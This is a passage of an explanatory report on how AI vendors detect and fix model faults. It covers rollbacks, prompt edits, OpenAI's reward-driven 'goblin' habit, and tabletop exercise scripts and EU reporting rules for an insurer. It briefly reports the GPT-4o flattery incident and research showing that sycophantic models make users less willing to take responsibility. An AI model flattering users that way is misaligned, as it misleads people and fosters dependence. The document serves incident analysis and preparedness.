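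Washington's prison department took the longest of all because nobody gave the repair priority, though it was a short job. Low priority also delays repairs at Microsoft, on a smaller scale. Chen and colleagues found that the least severe AI incidents there took much longer to fix than the serious ones. Staff often left the minor incidents open because they did little harm.

### When a vendor can skip the search

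A vendor that knows which release made things worse can undo it without knowing what went wrong. OpenAI withdrew the whole GPT-4o update before working out which part caused the flattery. Anthropic withdrew its token-selection code from Claude Sonnet 4 without ever reproducing the fault in that model.

In the Microsoft study, engineers ended 15.2% of the serious AI incidents by going back to an earlier version of the code or settings. They ended only 7.6% by correcting code, although bugs in code had caused 21.5%. Engineers have to write, test and release a correction, whereas the earlier version already exists.

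If no recent release is an obvious suspect, the vendor has to search for the cause. An unexpected answer from a model can come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's own mistake. Automated alerts make the search easier because they usually identify the failing service and often link to a repair guide. One alert in the study included an error showing that an application's secret keys had expired, so engineers found the cause almost immediately.

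A complaint from a person contains less of this information. When people reported AI incidents, staff had to pass 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% when monitors reported them. Quiet faults are usually reported by people, so they tend to take longer to diagnose as well as to detect.

### Four remedies and what they leave behind

| Remedy | Speed | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
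| Switching off a feature | Under an hour for Google, which had built a switch in advance | Whatever the feature has already changed elsewhere, such as a model's training |
| Editing the system prompt | Hours | The habit in the model's weights, and in products that use other instructions |
| Restoring the previous model | About a day for GPT-4o | Any faults in the old version, without the improvements in the new one |
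| Retraining | Usually weeks or months | The fault in every model trained before the correction |

A prompt edit is fast because it changes the text given to the model and leaves the model unchanged. But a new instruction can cause new problems. In April 2026, a length limit in the prompt, combined with other prompt changes, made Claude worse at coding. Anthropic had added the limit to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, which it also tried to do through training and changes to the display.

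Restoring an old version usually gives engineers time to make a proper repair. After Anthropic withdrew its token-selection code, it still had to deal with the fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Its engineers found during the investigation that the exact method was no longer much slower, so they switched to it and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Even that repair changed the answers slightly. Anthropic warned that the correct method might include or exclude different tokens at the edge of the permitted range, and that a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

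### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. A model might call a software bug a gremlin, for example.

The first clear signal came that same month. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. The habit may be older, since Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year.

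GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentioned goblins much more often, and OpenAI investigated again. This time the staff found a link to "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

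To find out why, the staff had Codex compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during training, with and without the creature words. A reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as goblins became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the instructions. OpenAI explains that a habit learned in one setting does not stay there, especially if the company reuses the model's answers as examples for later training. The examples used for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and further checks also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

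OpenAI published this explanation on 29 April 2026, five to six months after the first signal, but did not say on which day it identified the reward. The search took at most two months, because it began after the release of GPT-5.4 in March. For the four months before that, OpenAI knew about the increase but did not think it serious enough to pursue. Sorting the November count by personality might have revealed the link then, but OpenAI has not published how concentrated the words were at that stage.

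OpenAI then used three of the four remedies:

- **Switching off the feature.** It retired Nerdy in mid-March, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. About a third of them had come from other settings, so this step alone could not end the habit.
- **Changing the training.** It removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.
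- **Editing the prompt.** Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI told the model there not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo, the instruction appears twice in the prompt.

The prompt edit suppressed the habit only where OpenAI controlled the instructions. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) reports that people who used GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a separate tool for running AI agents, found that it called bugs gremlins and goblins. OpenClaw probably sends the model its own instructions instead of Codex's. The prompt edit was therefore a mitigation, and OpenAI had not yet removed the fault when it published its account.

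Restoring the previous model would have been a poor remedy in this case. Every release since GPT-5.1 had the habit to some degree, so OpenAI would have had to give up several generations of improvements to remove a few odd words.

### When people disagree about whether a change is a fault

No customer wants a computer that crashes on startup, so a vendor can withdraw the update without considering whether anyone would miss it. A change in behaviour usually has some supporters. OpenAI wrote that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming", and it published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction against mentioning goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) favoured leaving the habit alone.

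After the flattery incident, OpenAI argued that no single default could suit everyone. Personality settings such as Nerdy are one way to address this, but the goblin incident showed that training for one setting can affect people who never chose it.

Asking users to decide does not work well either, because they may prefer a version that harms them. The best evidence is the Stanford study of flattery summarised by Tom's Guide. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with analyses planned in advance and found that a single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

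An earlier version of the paper, Cheng (2025), reports that participants also trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again for similar questions. They did not notice the difference in candour. According to Stanford (2026), they rated both kinds of model as objective equally often. A vendor that decided whether to reverse the update by a vote or by the number of returning users would probably have kept the flattering GPT-4o.

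Some regressions also come with a gain in speed or cost, as the lower effort setting in Claude Code did. Such a change can be good for one person and bad for another. Suppose an update shortens the wait on each task by 20 seconds but lowers the success rate from 80% to 77%. A programmer who gives the model 20 tasks a day would wait about 6 minutes 40 seconds less each day and get 0.6 more failures on average.

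Whether the update is worth it depends on how long a failure takes to fix. The programmer breaks even at about 11 minutes per failure. Someone who needs 5 minutes gains from the update, but someone who needs 30 loses 18 minutes a day to save less than 7. Even if the vendor measures the waiting time and success rate exactly, it may still not know whether to undo the change, because that depends on whose time it counts.

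The argument over Claude Code was similar. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, replying to the complaints, confirmed that the settings had changed. Better data about the change itself would therefore not have ended the argument.

With the goblins, OpenAI had no gain to weigh against the harm, but the harm was small. Although the company could count the word precisely in November 2025, nobody had decided beforehand how common a harmless word must become to count as a fault, so a 175% rise did not oblige anyone to act.

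Anthropic's two deliberate changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 suggest that an unexpected loss is easier to act on. Anthropic had measured and accepted the loss from the lower effort setting in advance, and it was slow to reverse that change. But it removed the limit on answer length as soon as a test revealed a loss it had not expected. The limit had a benefit, since shorter answers use fewer tokens, but nobody at Anthropic had agreed to accept worse code in exchange.

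## What should a failure exercise assume about who notices, and when?

Companies that depend on somebody else's software often rehearse its failure in a tabletop exercise. The people who would handle the real emergency sit around a table, and a facilitator gives them pieces of information, called injects, at planned times. An inject might be a phone message, a printed alert or an email from a journalist. The participants explain what they would do next, without touching the real systems.

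If an exercise opens by telling participants that "the AI system is faulty", they practise finding the cause, informing customers and restoring the old version, but not noticing the fault. In a large crash, noticing takes only a few minutes, so little is left out. An exercise modelled on the misrouted Claude requests of August 2025 would leave out about three weeks.

To include detection, an exercise script has to state when each signal arrives, how it arrives and who receives it. An invented insurer can illustrate this for both crashes and changes in behaviour. Its 200 claims handlers use an AI assistant that drafts 2,000 letters a day between 09:00 and 17:00. The assistant's vendor updates it without asking the insurer.

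### A script for a crash

On a Tuesday, the vendor sends out an update that crashes the handlers' computers.

| Time | Inject | Signal | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | None (the vendor releases the update) | None | Nobody |
| 10:03 | The assistant has stopped responding on most computers | Automated alert | Engineer on call |
| 10:06 | Thirty handlers report that their computers keep restarting | Phone calls | IT help desk |
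| 10:25 | Other companies have the same trouble | Outage tracker | Press office |
| 11:00 | The vendor confirms that the morning's update is faulty | Status page | Head of IT |
| 11:18 | The vendor withdraws the update | Vendor's email | Head of IT |
| 11:30 | Forty computers still won't start | Help desk's count | Head of claims |
| 15:00 | Some of the delayed letters have a legal deadline the next day | Message from a handler | Head of claims |

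The early times are close to those of the crashes at OpenAI, Cloudflare and Google, and the 78 minutes are CrowdStrike's.

The assistant drafts 250 letters an hour, so losing it for 78 minutes delays about 325 letters. If the forty broken computers are out of use for repair for the rest of the day, the insurer loses a fifth of its capacity for 5.7 hours, which delays another 285.

By 11:18 the vendor has done its part, but the participants still have to decide who repairs the computers, in what order, and which letters cannot wait. The exercise can spend ten minutes on the alerts and the rest on those decisions.

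### A script for a regression

In the second script, the faulty update leaves the assistant running but introduces errors into 5% of its letters. An employee already checks 20 letters a day against the customers' files and normally finds errors in about one in 100. The script begins a week before the update, and the participants don't know when a fault will occur or whether there will be one.

| Working day | Inject | Signal | Who receives it |
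|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Wrong letters among each day's 20: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Check sheet | Claims team leader |
| 3 | A well-known engineer writes that the assistant's model has got "dumber" (false alarm) | Social media post | Press office |
| 4 | The vendor had half an hour of errors overnight and has fixed them | Status page | Head of IT |
| 6 | Volume, speed and error count are all normal (the vendor releases the faulty update) | Dashboard | Head of IT |
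| 6 to 10 | Wrong letters among each day's 20: 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 | Check sheet | Claims team leader |
| 8 | A customer's letter gives the wrong excess, the part of a claim that the customer pays | Phone call | Call centre |
| 9 | One handler finds the drafts careless, another finds them better than ever | Staff chat | Claims team leader |
| 13 | The vendor knows of no fault, and its status page lists none | Support reply | Head of IT |
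| 17 | Three customers complain, about a wrong sum, a missing paragraph and a wrong name | Letters | Complaints team |
| 20 | The vendor releases a corrected version, with notes that do not mention the fault | Release notes | Shared IT inbox |
| 29 | The vendor publishes the cause and the dates | Vendor's report | Head of IT |

The fault is live for 15 working days, from day 6 to day 20. The last two rows are based on the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic explained 13 days after fixing it. The insurer's own check is an addition, since customers' checks played little part in the published cases. An insurer that doesn't check its letters can leave out the rows for that check and see how much longer its staff take to notice the fault.

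The false alarm deliberately comes before the faulty update. If it came during the fault, participants who switched the assistant off because of it would stop the real fault by luck, and their mistake would count as a success.

Such alarms can be convincing. On 24 October 2026 Thariq Shihipar, who had announced 19 minutes earlier that he was leaving Anthropic's Claude Code team, posted "wait is it just me or is Opus 5.5 dumber". The post passed 900,000 views by the next afternoon, according to the blog techtrenches.dev. The public tracker LiveNerf had found no change up to the day before the post but had no reading yet for the day of the post, so the blog's author treats the question as open. In an exercise, the designer can decide that the post is wrong.

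Anthropic's status page also listed three periods of errors the night before that post and a fourth the day after. A team looking for the cause of bad answers may wrongly blame such errors, so the script includes some on day 4.

Each later complaint reaches a different person, and no single complaint is alarming. The daily check has the same weakness, because any team leader has seen two wrong letters in a day before and would put it down to bad luck. Over the whole second week, though, the sheet records six wrong letters in 100 instead of the usual one. An alarm set at four or more wrong letters a week would go off in about 86% of weeks with this fault and about 2% of healthy weeks, or roughly one false alarm a year. The script tests whether anybody adds up the week's errors. It also assumes that the employee compares each letter with the customer's file, because someone who reads only for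 tone and grammar would miss a wrong sum.

### What to measure

During the 15 days of the regression, the insurer sends 30,000 letters. Of these, 1,500 are bad but look fine, and many of the customers who receive them will never question them. In the crash, about 610 customers receive a letter late.

Every working day of delay adds 100 bad letters, so the exercise should record the day on which somebody first suggests that the assistant itself is at fault. The count starts on day 6, when the vendor releases the update, because counting from the first complaint would leave out the days before anyone complained. A team that adds up the sheet on the evening of day 10 and acts the next morning stops the fault at 500 bad letters. If somebody suspects the assistant on day 3, before the update, the team has not failed as long as it looks at the check sheet, finds nothing and carries on.

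A suspicion doesn't protect customers until somebody with authority acts on it, so the exercise should record the time of that decision separately. Having employees read all 2,000 letters a day before they go out, at four minutes each, would take 133 hours a day, or about 17 people working full time, and a call-centre worker can't order that. The head of claims could switch to another vendor's model, but only if the insurer has already tested that model on its own letters. The facilitator should note whom the participants tried to reach and whether that person believed them.

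Banks seem to find this step hard. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, a vendor's blog post, cites a June 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of 230 banking professionals named kill-switch protocols or the reporting of AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. CIMCON overstates this result when it concludes that nearly three in four banks aren't confident they could shut down a faulty model. The respondents were individuals choosing a weakest area, and the figure combines shutting down a model with reporting failures.

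The insurer must also find out which past letters the fault spoiled. Suppose the faulty version wrote only one letter in ten and spoiled half of those, which gives the same 1,500 bad letters. If the insurer logged which version wrote each letter, its staff have 3,000 letters to check, which takes 200 hours. Without the log, they have to check all 30,000, which takes 2,000 hours. If the faulty version wrote every letter, the log confirms the dates, but staff still have to read them all.

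Logging only the model's name may also give too little detail. In the Claude fault of August 2025, some requests for Sonnet 4 went to misconfigured servers, so a customer's records would probably have shown "Sonnet 4" for good and bad answers alike. Recording the time, cloud platform and vendor's reference number for each request would at least let a willing vendor match a letter to a server.

The facilitator can test whether staff can trace letters without any role-play, by picking ten real ones from the previous month and asking which version, instructions and settings produced each. The facilitator then records how many letters staff can trace and how long it takes.

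### When the legal clocks start

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents since January 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines for those reports. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents and sets the deadlines for doing so.

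| Report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, first notification | The firm classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after the firm became aware of the incident |
| DORA, intermediate report | The firm sends the first notification | 72 hours |
| DORA, final report | The firm sends its latest intermediate report | One month |
| Article 73, most serious incidents | The provider or, where applicable, the user of the system becomes aware | 15 days |
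| Article 73, a death | The same | 10 days |
| Article 73, a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | 2 days |

DORA's 24-hour reporting limit does not apply if a firm takes longer than that to classify an incident as major. The firm then has four hours from the classification to report the incident, however late the classification comes. Neither this regulation nor the European Commission's separate rules on classification sets a deadline for classifying a single incident. A regression therefore has no fixed reporting deadline until staff have noticed it and classified it as major.

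The insurer's regression could well count as a major incident. To be major, an incident must affect a critical service and, unless it involves a break-in that may lose data, meet two further thresholds. If claims handling is critical, the regression meets one threshold by lasting more than 24 hours and another when different customers complain repeatedly. It doesn't meet the threshold of 10% of customers affected, because only 5% receive bad letters. Checking the letters might meet a fourth threshold, €100,000 in costs and losses. Hiring temporary staff for 2,000 hours at €60 an hour would cost €120,000, but a good log would cut the work to 200 hours and the cost to €12,000.

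Someone first has to decide that a batch of poor letters is an incident. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A firm could argue that a model that only writes worse letters does not compromise security.

The insurer's 610 late letters would take the 78-minute crash past the two-hour limit for downtime. Where an outage leaves a backlog, the rules count downtime until the firm has delivered the delayed service. The crash would still need to meet a second threshold, such as media coverage, to count as major. If staff became aware at 10:03 and classified the crash as major at noon, the first notification would be due by 16:00.

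Article 73 depends less on classification, because its reporting deadline runs from awareness of the serious incident. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and may send an incomplete report first. But the harm has to be severe, for example a death, serious damage to somebody's health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. A wrong excess in a letter is none of these. A hospital that knew a patient had been harmed but did not suspect the software would probably not be aware of a serious incident as the Act defines it.

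Few systems are subject to Article 73 yet, and its reporting duty seems to start before there are any it clearly covers. The start date is 2 August 2026, and the amending law published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not appear to change it. That law, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the rules that define high-risk systems and set the duties for them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise no longer treats August 2026 as the start of the full high-risk regime.

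Even after 2027, most systems already on the market will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. An accidental routing error would hardly count as such a change. An assistant that only drafts letters is unlikely to be high-risk anyway, but one that sets prices for life or health insurance would be.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that serious incident reports will go to the EU's AI Office when it supervises the system, as it does when one company makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template with its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), on 26 September 2025, eight weeks after the Act's deadline for guidance.

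An exercise can use DORA's incident reporting forms as an inject. The first notification must state when the firm detected the incident and how it discovered it, and the intermediate report must add when the incident occurred. On day 17 the facilitator could ask the participants to fill in these three fields. If they can't give the date of occurrence, they have found a gap in their logs.

### Exercises and scenarios already published

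Published exercises about AI deal mostly with attacks. In June 2024, CISA, the US government's cyber agency, ran its first AI tabletop exercise with private companies. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. Participants in such an exercise already know what kind of trouble to expect, so it is a poor test of how long people would take to notice a quiet fault.

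CISA has since held a second exercise. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the aim of both as looking beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents, to improve how companies and governments share information and work together. That coordination takes place after someone has recognised an incident.

Financial scenarios have a similar bias towards sudden events. A Spanish research paper, *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), calibrates its four scenarios to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, the turmoil in yen trading in August 2024 and the CrowdStrike outage. All four events were obvious within days at most, and the flash crash within minutes, so a scenario calibrated to them will probably make its fault obvious just as fast. The European Systemic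 Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, includes a hypothetical scenario in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), but that scenario is about AI that makes attacks on banks easier.

*Banking's AI shift becomes a regulatory stability test amid tougher QA controls*, in the trade publication QA Financial, still asks, "Should AI performance degradation be included in stress scenarios?" Exercises from health bodies in which an AI tool gradually gets worse unnoticed are even harder to find, although a wrong dose or a missed scan could do far more harm than a wrong letter. For now, anyone who wants a slow fault in an exercise has to write the script from real cases.

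### The case against a long script

Long exercises take up a lot of experts' time. CISA's four-hour exercise with more than 50 experts used over 200 hours of their time, not counting preparation. Most participants would think it a waste to spend the first hour on a dashboard that looked normal and one puzzled customer.

They don't all need to be in the room, though. The regression script has about six recipients, and if each spends ten minutes a day on it over 29 working days, the total is 29 hours. Spreading the exercise out also preserves details that a one-afternoon exercise would lose, such as the call-centre worker who took the call on day 8 being on holiday by day 17. The drawback is that fake complaints circulate alongside real ones for six weeks, so every inject needs a clear label, and somebody has to be ready to stop the exercise if a real incident begins.

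An insurer that wants everyone together can hand out one day's injects every eight minutes and finish in just under four hours. A company that mainly wants to practise repair should run the crash script, which needs no long wait.

The timing is also partly guesswork, because the intervals behind the regression script come from a handful of faults, most of them at Anthropic. A designer can't know whether the written complaints should arrive on day 12 or day 17, but can run the script twice with different dates and see whether the result changes. Opening the script with "the AI system is faulty" would also be a guess, because it assumes that detection takes no time, which is nearly always wrong for quiet faults. Some of the timing needs no guess, because the insurer can calculate from its sample size and usual error rate how soon its check would pick up a fault of a given size.

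A harder problem is that people in an exercise expect something to go wrong. A claims team leader who would ignore two bad letters in normal work will check them more carefully when a facilitator hands them over. The healthy first week, the false alarm and the warning that there may be no fault reduce this effect but can't remove it. If the team takes nine days to suspect the assistant in a rehearsal, the insurer should plan for a real fault to take longer.
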